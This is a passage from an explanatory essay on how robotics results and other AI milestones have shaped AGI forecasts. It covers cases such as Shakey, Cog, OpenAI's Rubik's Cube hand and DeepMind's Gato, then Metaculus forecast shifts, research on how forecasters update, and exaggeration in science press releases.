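The dispute matters little, because the other forecasts were also too early. The 15-year forecast that Darrach heard from other researchers implied general intelligence by 1985, and Minsky's own published forecast implied it by the 1990s at the latest, on most readings of "a generation". By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

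The US defence research agency DARPA moved its funding to more applied work, and the Shakey project ended in 1972. Kuipers and colleagues write that the robot's abilities never reached the team's original aims. The software methods developed for it were much more successful. To plan Shakey's routes, the team invented A*, a search method that ranks each possible stopping point by the distance already covered plus an estimate of the distance left. Most map software and the Mars rover Curiosity now find routes with descendants of A*. Most modern planning programs also still describe an action as the team did, by what must be true before it and what changes after it.

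### Cog

Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein began the Cog project at MIT in 1993. Cog was a humanoid from the waist up, with cameras for eyes. Over several years it learned to follow moving things with its eyes and to reach for what it was looking at. It could also turn a crank and play with a Slinky, using simple circuits that adjusted to the feel of the object.

Brooks and Stein proposed that the robot, Cog, would learn to think by building on its bodily experience, moving to more and more abstract tasks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who took part in the project, wrote that Cog would go through a long artificial infancy. Because these statements described a research plan, they were more modest than the Navy's claims for the perceptron, but they still laid out a route from reaching and grasping to thought.

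Cog acquired a collection of separate skills, but they didn't grow into abstract thinking as expected. Work on Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. Cynthia Breazeal, one of Brooks's students, worked on Cog and then built Kismet, a robot head that influenced later research on how robots and people interact.

Cog's failure is only weak evidence against the idea that intelligence grows out of a body, although it is sometimes cited as a reason to reject it. With the computers and sensors of the 1990s, the project would probably have stalled even if Brooks was right. To use invented numbers, if the chance of stalling was 95% with a sound theory and 99% with an unsound one, the likelihood ratio in favor of the theory being unsound is only 1.04.

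### The Rubik's Cube hand

In October 2019, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues reported in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI had solved the puzzle. They trained the hand's control network entirely in simulation. Their algorithm kept changing details of the simulated world, such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers, and widened the range of changes as the network improved. A network that can handle thousands of slightly different simulated hands is more likely to work on a real one.

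OpenAI reported that the hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that took 15 turns to undo, and 20% of the time on the hardest ones, which took 26. Each figure came from ten trials. Two successes in ten on the hardest scrambles are compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 51%.

Akkaya and colleagues called solving a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand a manipulation problem of "unprecedented complexity". They saw clear signs that the network was learning how to learn, because it adapted to the real hand while controlling it. OpenAI added that human-level dexterity was on the path to general-purpose robots. Since the company's stated mission was AGI, readers could easily infer that the result was a step toward it.

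Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of AI hype, said the announcement was misleading. A conventional algorithm from the 1990s, not the network, worked out which turns would solve the cube. For the headline results, sensors inside the cube also reported the position of its faces. Marcus pointed out that the work showed great skill with only one object, which leaves open whether the hand could manage a screwdriver.

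OpenAI had disclosed the algorithm, and it's fair to say that turning the cube was the hard part. Only the objection about a single object matters for AGI. The same team had earlier taught the hand to turn a block, but being able to turn a block and a cube doesn't make the hand general-purpose.

OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020, which became public the following July. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that a shortage of data had held robotics back and that progress was much faster in fields with plenty of it. By then the company had published GPT-3. OpenAI was a reasonable company to watch for progress toward AGI, but its robot hand was the wrong project to judge that progress by.

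### The first-step fallacy

These stories seem to share a mistake that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the linguist and philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". If they were, every improvement would count as progress. Mitchell also repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who likened this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon. The monkey does get a little closer, but it can't reach the Moon by climbing taller trees.

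Many people in the 1950s thought that building a machine to read letters would be a first step towards one that could recognise things in general. In 1963 the computer scientist Lawrence Roberts, whom Nilsson quotes, wrote that attempts to make machines read letters, including his own, had not led very far. He thought that studying flat shapes led researchers away from the methods they needed to recognise solid objects.

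Roberts seemed right for decades, but reading characters did turn out to be a step towards general vision, by a method that nobody had in 1963. In the late 1980s and 1990s, Yann LeCun and others built neural networks that read handwritten digits. A much larger network of the same kind won the 2012 ImageNet contest by recognising photographs of everyday things.

This suggests a limit to Dreyfus's point. It is a mistake to infer from an improvement that it lies on the path to AGI, but just as bad to infer that it doesn't. Even if we knew that an improvement was on the path, we wouldn't know how long the path is. The perceptron is an ancestor of today's best AI systems, and it preceded them by more than sixty years.

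Mitchell counts this as the first of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. Another is to assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Life made this mistake when it described checkers and chess programs as forerunners of Shakey's reasoning. So did anyone who was impressed that the robot hand could *solve* a Rubik's Cube, since a cheap computer can work out the moves. The difficult part was manipulating the cube, which a child can do.

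Mitchell also warns against what the computer scientist Drew McDermott called wishful mnemonics, which are names that assume a program has the ability its makers hope for. In 1976 McDermott advised calling the main part of a program "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and then seeing whether anyone still believed it understood something.

His test works well on Shakey. Darrach wrote that the robot had an ego, which monitored its other faculties. This was probably the software the engineers called PLANEX, which Kuipers and colleagues describe as a program that checked whether a plan was working and made a new one if it wasn't. That was clever and useful in 1970, but nobody would have called the robot a person because it could do that. It would help to apply the same test to the phrase "robots that teach themselves".

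The remaining fallacy, in Mitchell's view, is to think that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body. The cases fit this one less well. Brooks designed Cog to avoid this mistake, and Cog stalled. GPT-3 had no body, and it did much more to advance the kind of intelligence that most definitions of AGI are based on.

Mitchell lists GPT-3, along with the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's Watson, among the machines that people wrongly took for first steps toward general intelligence. That was a reasonable judgement in 2021, but it looks worse now that one of GPT-3's successors has got more than halfway to the full AGI score defined by Hendrycks and colleagues. One can still argue that the rest needs something else entirely, and that GPT-3 was therefore not a step toward general intelligence, but the burden of proof is now on whoever argues this.

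### Two results that did mark a turn

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs sorted new photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right label wasn't among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

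Other groups copied the method almost at once. Most entries in 2013 used deep networks, and the winning error rate fell to about 12% that year, 7% in 2014 and under 4% in 2015. Researchers also found that a network trained on ImageNet was a good starting point for other visual tasks, such as locating objects in a picture. Krizhevsky and his co-authors had written in their paper that faster chips and larger datasets should be enough to improve their results.

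In May 2020, Tom Brown and others at OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind. The main surprise was that it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. It scored 86.4% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, where the previous best was 68.0%.

GPT-3 also had obvious failures, and anyone who wanted to dismiss it could cite plenty of them. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing.

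The stronger evidence was in the comparison of sizes. Brown and his colleagues had trained eight versions of the model, and the larger ones were generally better at learning from examples. The version with 13 billion parameters could add two-digit numbers about half the time, while the full model always got them right. A few months earlier, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI had found that a model's prediction error fell smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grew, if it had enough data and training:

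prediction error ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore cut the error by about 16%. The improvement was slow but regular, so readers in 2020 had some reason to expect an even larger model to do better, though they couldn't know which abilities it would have.

### What people could see at the time

The ImageNet network and GPT-3 shared some features that a careful reader could have noticed at the time. The table compares them with the earlier cases and with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997.

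| Result | Lead on a public test | Did others repeat it soon? | Did it improve with scale? | Did the method work on other tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | No such test | Yes, on simple patterns | Not shown | Simple patterns only |
| Shakey | No such test | Parts of the software | Not shown | Route-finding and planning |
| Cog | No such test | Not as a whole | Not shown | A few separate skills |
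| Rubik's Cube hand | No such test | Later, with other objects | Yes, with longer training | A block |
| Deep Blue | Narrow win | Yes, within about ten years | Yes, with faster search | Mostly other board games |
| ImageNet network | Very large | Yes, within a year | Yes | Many visual tasks |
| GPT-3 | Large on some tests, none on others | Within about a year | Yes | Dozens of language tasks |

A public test matters because the developer doesn't choose the questions. The robots in the table worked in rooms, or on objects, that their makers had picked. Public tests have always been harder to arrange in robotics, because a set of photographs is much easier to share among many laboratories than a physical test environment such as a kitchen.

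Quick replication was a less reliable sign. Few organisations could afford to train a model as big as GPT-3, and OpenAI didn't release it, so comparable models took about a year to appear. A forecaster who waited for one before taking GPT-3 seriously would have lost a little time.

Improvement with scale did not by itself make a machine a step to general intelligence. Faster search improved the chess of Deep Blue and its successors until a program on an ordinary computer could beat the world champion, but a program that searches chess moves doesn't learn to read. With more simulated practice, the Rubik's Cube hand likewise got better at the task it practiced, turning the cube.

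The cases differ most clearly in the last column. The same network design helped with many visual tasks, and the same language model helped with many language tasks, before anyone had built a product around either. Robot training has yet to show a comparable benefit outside robotics.

The table has only two successes, though, and it is easy to find features that two successes share. Someone who had chosen these columns in 2011 and then applied them would deserve much more credit than someone who chooses them now.

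### How often technology jumps ahead of its trend

Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked through the history of technology for sudden jumps ahead of the trend. They measured each one by how many years of ordinary progress it was worth:

size of jump in years = (new value − value expected from the trend) / progress per year before the jump

They found ten clear cases in which a single advance equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain. The first nuclear weapons are among the ten because they released so much more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and an Egyptian pyramid are also among the ten.

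Jumps of this size do happen. But Grace and her colleagues looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them, so jumps should be less common among technologies in general than among the trends they studied.

The 2012 ImageNet result is not one of the big jumps. The winning error rate fell 2.4 points, from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. Another fall of that size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. The actual rate was 15.3%, which is 8.1 points lower, or about 3.4 years of progress at 2.4 points a year. Two earlier contests make a very short trend, but AI Impacts also concluded that the result was less than ten years ahead of past progress.

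GPT-3's prediction error was roughly on the curve for smaller models, so by that measure it was arguably not a jump. Both of the results that best deserve to be called turning points therefore departed only modestly from trend. They mattered because they showed that a method would keep improving and that many people could use it. A forecaster who waits for a jump on the scale of the atomic bomb would have missed both.

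It therefore helps to work out the trend before deciding how surprising a robotics result is. If robots' success rate in unfamiliar kitchens has been rising by 10 percentage points a year, a new model that gains 25 points in one year is a year and a half ahead of schedule. Someone who thinks robotics is the bottleneck then has a reason to expect AGI up to a year and a half sooner. If the gain also came from a method that others can scale up, progress in the following years matters more than the initial jump.

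### Why famous failures don't give a base rate

The perceptron, Shakey, Cog and the Rubik's Cube hand all failed to bring general intelligence within a few years, but four cases are too few to show that such claims are nearly always wrong. Even if someone had picked these four at random, zero successes in four would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 49%. They are also not a random sample, because people retell the cases that make good cautionary tales.

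Suppose there have been 1,000 claims of this kind and 50 were right, a success rate of 5%. A historian of turning points might remember 20% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones, which makes 10 successes and 19 failures, or a success rate of 34%. A critic who collects only failed predictions would report 0%. Neither writer has said anything false, but their choice of cases distorts the rate.

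It is also unclear which projects should count as failures. The perceptron looked like a dead end in 1975 but now seems to be an early form of today's neural networks. Shakey never became an electronic person, but the project was very successful as a source of algorithms. Projects also end for reasons that have little to do with their ideas, such as DARPA's change of priorities or OpenAI's preference for fields with more data.

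The size of the claim also matters. The same machine could get the headline "This robot brings AGI within eight years" or "This method will turn out to be useful on the way to AGI." Predicting AGI within eight years of Rosenblatt's perceptron would have been wrong, though it was probably right to claim that the method would be useful on the way to AGI.

A proper base rate would need a complete list of such claims. Someone could collect every robotics result that a company or newspaper called a step towards AGI in 2026, write down now what would show that each claim was right, and score the list in 2036. Doing the same for 1958 would be much harder, because most of the claims that came to nothing were probably reported in newspapers and then forgotten.

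## How forecasters have reacted to single results

Forecasting sites record what people expected at the time, so they show how far a result moved opinion. The clearest case involving a robot is Gato, a network DeepMind announced in May 2022 that could stack blocks with a real robot arm, play video games and hold a simple conversation. Forecasters on Metaculus responded by moving their AGI forecasts sharply earlier.

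### What Gato could do

Gato treated every task as a matter of predicting the next item in a sequence, as a language model does. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, explain that they turned pieces of words, button presses and joint movements into whole numbers, and cut images into small squares. The network then learned from long sequences of these by reducing this quantity:

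training error = −Σ log P(next item | all earlier items), summed over text and actions only

The researchers usually started Gato on a task by showing it part of a successful demonstration. Gato then read what the camera or game showed, produced an action, and read the result. The researchers kept it to 1.2 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as GPT-3, so that it would be fast enough to control a robot arm in real time.

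For games and simulated robots, Gato mostly learned by copying specialist programs that had each mastered one kind of task. It scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%. The tasks were less varied than their number suggests, since 254 came from a single 3D navigation program and 79 were Atari games. Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 of those Atari games. Its conversation was usually relevant, but Reed and colleagues describe it as often superficial or wrong.

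Gato had 20 seconds to stack a red block on a blue one with a robot arm while ignoring a green one. With block shapes absent from its training, it succeeded about as often as an earlier network that only stacked blocks. So Gato could do hundreds of other tasks without becoming worse at stacking, but learning them didn't clearly make it better either.

For AGI, whether learning one task helps a system learn another matters much more than how many tasks it can do. Reed and colleagues tested whether learning carries over in this way by keeping four tasks out of training. They trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of data, then gave each a limited number of demonstrations of the task it hadn't seen.

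| New task | Did adding data from other programs help? | Did text and images alone help? |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Yes | No |
| Assembly with a simulated arm | Slightly | No, they made it worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No clear benefit | Yes |
| Atari boxing | No | No |

In the boxing game, a network with no earlier training seemed to do best. These are mixed results for a system promoted for its generality, although the networks were small and a larger one might have gained more from earlier training.

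Gato's earlier training helped it a lot on one new task with the real arm. After 500 demonstrations of putting the blue block on the green one, it succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had already learned from thousands of recordings of the same arm putting red blocks on blue ones, so this was useful transfer between two very similar tasks.

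Some readers wrongly concluded from another stacking result that Gato had overtaken the best specialist. When Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on recordings of the test blocks, it matched a system they called the "expert" after ten recordings and beat it after 100 or 1,000. That "expert" was a baseline that had practised only with other blocks. The paper's upper bound is a different system, trained on 35,000 recordings of the test blocks.

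### How far the forecasts moved

Forecasts on the Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" had already moved a month before Gato. The question requires one system that can succeed at a Turing test, a language test, a maths exam and an Atari game. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the median had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then dropped to 2033 within a week. Three software results had just come out: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been using their computing power inefficiently.

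Gato followed in May and moved the median earlier again. By early 2023 the median was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The table shows forecasts for this question and the harder one on "general AI", which also requires a robot to assemble a model car.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
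| Early 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | No figure | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus, with the general AI figure from that question's own page |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
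| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The median forecast for weakly general AI moved almost 17 years earlier in about a year. January 2026 then passed with the question still open, and by July 2026 the median had moved later, to August 2028. That doesn't prove that forecasters overreacted in 2022 and 2023, because a median of January 2026 leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later. If the latest median is about right, the early 2023 forecast was off by less than two years and the early 2022 forecast by 15.

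The forecast for the same question had also been 2033 in 2020, before it drifted into the 2040s. So much of the fall in April 2022 only returned the forecast to its level of two years earlier.

### Why one forecaster moved by eight years

David Johnston, who had a forecast on the weakly general question, explained his reaction to Gato in a comment under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). He moved his median from 2034 to 2026. His main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to build a single system that handled both language and games, since researchers might have developed each ability separately and left the question open for years after they could have met its criteria.

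His reasoning depends on the fact that two things have to happen before the question can resolve:

date of resolution = the later of (date the abilities exist, date someone combines them)

Suppose the abilities will exist in 2026, but nobody will want to combine them until 2034. A result that brings the second date forward to 2026 moves the forecast by eight years, even if the abilities arrive no sooner. This is a good reason to make a large change to a forecast for this question, but a poor one to make the same change to a forecast of when software will outperform accountants.

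Even for this question, Gato left a lot undone. Johnston wrote that it did "exactly these tasks", but *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game named in the criteria, isn't among the 23 games in which Gato reached the average human score. Reed and colleagues also don't report that it passed a Turing test or sat a maths exam. Gato resolved Johnston's doubt about whether a laboratory would be interested in combining the tasks, but it was much weaker evidence of how soon a system would do all four well.

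Johnston's argument did not involve the robot arm. The weakly general question has no physical requirement, so a version of Gato that only talked and played games would have given Johnston the same reason to revise the forecast. The fall in the median does not by itself show that forecasters were impressed by a robot, since they may have been responding to another part of the result.

### Other reasons for the fall

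Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who commented on the same post, thought the Metaculus forecast should have changed before Gato appeared. In his view, Gato "just put together components that were already published in the last few years." Someone who had followed those papers should have thought such a system fairly likely, and a success they expected can't justify a large change in their forecast.

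Kokotajlo and Johnston can both be right, since the parts were public and it was still uncertain whether anybody would combine them. But the more obvious the combination was in 2021, the less reason Johnston had to doubt that somebody would try it.

*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* raises a similar problem about April, when forecasters cut the expected wait from about 20 years to about 10. The new results seemed no bigger than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, and the blog counts four or five equally exciting ones in the previous decade. If each such result halved the wait, four would reduce 20 years to 15 months. A forecaster who expects more such results, and expects to react to them this way, should have started with an earlier date.

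The median can also move without any forecaster changing their mind. The Decoder reports that the number of forecasters on the question grew from about 20 to 747. Suppose 300 people have made forecasts and publicity brings in 75 more, who all choose early dates. In date order, the middle of the 375 forecasts is the 188th. Because the 75 new forecasts come first, this is the 113th of the original 300, so the new median is a date by which only 38% of the original forecasters had expected AGI. When forecasts are widely spread, the newcomers alone could move the median by years.

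The newcomers might have had better reasons than the existing forecasters. But a shift caused by their arrival isn't evidence that one result persuaded informed people, and only the individual forecasts could show how large that shift was.

Social influence may also have played a part. Many people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* notes that a debate there had earlier moved the forecast on a related question by a few percentage points. In April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a very pessimistic essay on the forum. The essay contained little new about dates, but it frightened many readers. The blog raises concerns about a possible information cascade, in which people copy each other's conclusions and treat the agreement as evidence.

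Johnston wrote that he tended to "defer somewhat to the community". This is often sensible, since groups usually forecast better than most of their members. But if a hundred people each change their forecast partly because the median has moved, their agreement contains much less information than a hundred independent judgements would.

New evidence was certainly one of these causes, because Johnston gives a specific and reasonable account of what he learned. But the available figures don't show how much each cause contributed, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how strong that evidence was.

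### Do good forecasters make small changes?

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how people change their forecasts when the answers are known. They used a tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015 and looked at 515 people and 481 questions. For a yes-or-no question, each forecast received a Brier score:

Brier score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

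A lower score is better. Someone who gave 70% to the right answer scored 0.18, and someone who gave it 30% scored 0.98.

The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points at a time. Those who made small, frequent changes scored about half a standard deviation better than average, while those who made large, rare ones scored about half a standard deviation worse. "Superforecasters", the top 2% of each season, later averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per change.

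Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller or larger changes and found that people's actual changes were nearly the right size. Making them 20% to 30% larger would have improved the scores by only 0.3%, so the results don't suggest that forecasters should simply react less to news. The people who made small changes did well mostly because their first forecasts were good, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than others and improved over time.

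Small changes were therefore partly a sign of skill and not its cause. Someone with a bad forecast won't improve it by moving slowly.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, received about an hour of training in skills such as finding base rates and combining evidence. The researchers explain in Scientific American that the trained group then made smaller, more frequent changes to its forecasts and became more accurate. Since the training wasn't designed to change how people updated, this suggests that good reasoning tends to produce small updates, at least on questions like these.

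Johnston gave only dates, but if, for illustration, he had initially given the weakly general question a 25% chance of resolving by the end of 2026, moving his median to that date raised the chance by about 25 points. That is larger than the tournament's average change and more than double the superforecasters'. It is still well within what a reasonable person might do after learning that their main doubt was mistaken.

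The study also gives some support to Kokotajlo's complaint. Someone who reads robotics papers every month learns about the parts of a system like Gato one by one and can adjust their timeline a little each time, while someone who pays attention only when a video becomes famous has several years of news to catch up on. The second person's large change may be right, but they should attribute it to all of that news rather than to the robot in the video.

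These findings may not carry over to AGI. The median question in the study lasted 81 days, and *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) notes that the tournament's forecasts reached at most 549 days ahead. The participants also saw their scores during the season, whereas no one has had repeated outcomes from which to learn to forecast AGI's arrival.

### Forecasts about laundry, running and Lego

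Forecasts of particular physical feats are easier to check. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and asked the same questions again in 2022. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the dates by which the median researcher saw a 50% chance of success. Three of the milestones are plainly physical.

| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 |
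|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | Mid-2021 | 2027 |
| Beat the best humans in a 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for laundry moved five and a half years later and the forecast for running moved six, so researchers in 2022 thought these feats were about as far away as researchers had in 2016. The median shift across all the milestones was three years. Alexander suggests that people often choose a timeframe that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years, and repeat it whenever someone asks.

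The 2016 forecast for laundry was clearly too early. Physical Intelligence's robots can now fold shirts for hours, but an 80% success rate at folding a T-shirt with an unfamiliar robot is far below what the best humans achieve. The 2022 forecast could still turn out right.

The opposite happened with running. Beijing has held a half-marathon for humanoids since April 2025, when the winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about 2 hours and 40 minutes. In April 2026 a robot from the phone maker Honor won in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. At that average pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, while the fastest people take between 12 and 13. If this counts as meeting the milestone, the researchers of 2016 predicted the right year, and those of 2022 were six years too late.

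A robot that becomes three times as fast in a year has made an enormous improvement on one task that its makers knew in advance, with the help of better motors, cooling and balance. The task didn't require it to work out what to do in an unfamiliar kitchen. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether robots can cope with new tasks, but forecasters who thought that inadequate legs were delaying useful humanoids should take it seriously.

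AGI forecasts hardly moved around the time of the race. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier by four months, from June 2033 to February 2033, while the median for weakly general AI moved later by eight months. Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in the same period, so the four-month shift can't be attributed to the race. Robotics news may have brought the first forecast forward while something else delayed the second, but the effect would have been small.

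That response seems reasonable because neither question requires a robot to run. It also shows that impressive robots don't automatically make forecasters rush to predict earlier dates.

The surveyed researchers also made a worse error in the opposite direction. An AI beat top poker players in 2019, and Grace's judges agreed that this met one of her milestones, but in the second survey, in 2022, the researchers still predicted that milestone for 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after that survey and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Of the nine milestones that Alexander counts as met, eight were met before the date by which the researchers had thought success even 10% likely.

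Experts can underreact to a result because they haven't noticed it. Many of the people surveyed worked on narrow problems and had no particular reason to follow poker. For the same reason, roboticists and software researchers may have views of AGI that are out of date about each other's fields.

The wording of a survey question can affect forecasts more than any result. In the 2016 survey, some researchers gave a median answer of 2061 when asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The median answer for when machines could do every *occupation* was 2138, 77 years later, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. It's worth checking that the question and the respondents stayed the same before crediting a robot with a shift of a few years in a survey.

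### What moves forecasts now

Kokotajlo now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, which regularly publishes updated timelines. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Before AGI, it expects an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

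The group estimates the date in three ways, from the length of programming task that an AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from the revenue of the leading AI company. It trusts the second most. In its simplest version, the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median guesses are that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast today, which was the top of the range in a study by METR, the answer would be about 33 months. (METR thinks its study underestimated the effect, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.)

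All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat reassuring. The agreement should reassure him only a little, because the methods partly measure the same trend. Better programming AI would lengthen the tasks AI can complete, speed up programmers and raise revenue. The group also admits that its members may have chosen numbers that fit what they already believed.

None of the three inputs comes from robotics. A humanoid robot that could clean any kitchen in the world would not change the 21-month figure unless it earned the leading AI company a lot of revenue or used a method that also improved programming.

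Robots could matter more after the automated coder arrives. Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, expects progress from then on to be faster than the group's model predicts, partly because AI will automate the production of computer hardware. A relevant result for him would be robots that built or repaired chip-making equipment with little human help. Such robots would bring the most advanced systems closer without changing the date of the automated coder.

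People can also agree about every capability and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes this point about benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. One person may expect AGI late because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, while another may expect scores to rise fast but consider them weak evidence of general intelligence. A surprising score should change the first person's AGI forecast but may not change the second's. Likewise, someone who has always expected capable robots can watch one tidy an unfamiliar home without changing their AGI forecast.

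The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has a median forecast of 2050, still far later than Kokotajlo's or Metaculus's. Since the panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, robotics could change these experts' forecasts only by producing something that helps with desk work. A good candidate would be a method that lets a system learn new jobs for months without forgetting old ones, first shown on a robot and then repeated in software that did a professional's work.

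The Metaculus question on general AI is the only one of these forecasts that a robot could bring forward directly. Its median fell by almost two years between July and October 2026, from October 2032 to November 2030. But the median for weakly general AI, which has no robot condition, also fell by almost a year in those months, so much of the movement probably came from software. A robot that assembled the model car from written instructions would meet one of the general AI question's four conditions. If these forecasters were waiting for robotics, the median for general AI should then fall while the median for weakly general AI stays roughly the same.

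## How a result becomes an AGI claim, and how to check one

Most people hear about a robotics result third-hand. Researchers do the work, a press office or chief executive announces it, and journalists rewrite the announcement. A claim can be exaggerated at each stage, and researchers have measured where this happens most, though mainly in health news.

### Exaggeration in health news

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in one of three ways.

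| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of stories, if the release exaggerated | Share of stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A result in animals applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If every release led to the same number of stories, about 69% of the stories with an exaggerated causal claim would have followed an exaggerated release. Readers who suspect hype should therefore check the release before blaming the journalist. Bratton, Adams and colleagues found the same association in releases from 2014 and 2015 (*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, 2019).

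The association doesn't prove that careful releases would produce careful news, because some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this with a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine press offices. They left 89 alone. In 64 they proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, in 79 they proposed an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause, and in 80 they proposed both.

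News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had proposed matching headlines and claims, and 52% of the time otherwise. That is a small effect, but press officers could reject the proposals. When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by what they contained, the figures were 60% and 32%. The true effect may be somewhere between the two estimates, because the second comparison is not random. Press officers who accept a cautious headline may differ from those who don't.

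Cautious releases didn't seem to get less coverage. In the trial, 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had proposed matching claims. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues had similarly found that, among 996 releases by universities and journals, exaggerated ones got no more coverage than others and those with caveats got no less.

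### How far this carries over to AI

Studies of AI news have mostly examined which sources journalists rely on. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources they cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures show that companies set much of the agenda, but not how often the articles exaggerated.

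Measuring that would be harder than it was for health. Sumner and colleagues could compare each press release with a peer-reviewed paper, whereas a robotics company may publish only a video and a blog post. Companies can also reach the public without journalists. When Figure tested its robots in rented homes in September 2026, an archived copy of its chief executive's post (Adcock, 2026) showed 1.4 million views. The finding that exaggeration doesn't attract more coverage may therefore not apply to posts like this.

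The health percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to AI. They also can't replace the invented 30% chance of an unfounded announcement in the earlier calculation, because an exaggerated health release usually has a real study behind it. But people make the same kind of mistake about AI. Inferring general intelligence from success at a game is much like inferring a human cure from a result in mice, and this kind of leap often happens before a journalist is involved.

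### What people gain from the claim

Companies that forecast breakthroughs also want customers, staff and investment. Unitree went public in August 2026, before its chief executive, Wang Xingxing, forecast a breakthrough within one or two years. Global Times' *Humanoid robots' 'ChatGPT moment' could come by 2027* (2026) puts the company's share price at 388 times its earnings, against an industry average of about 40. Investors will pay that much only if they expect enormous growth, so Wang has an interest in encouraging that expectation. Readers can weigh his forecast against the warning Unitree gave investors under its legal duties, which said that the industry was at an early stage and that the company's shares might be overvalued.

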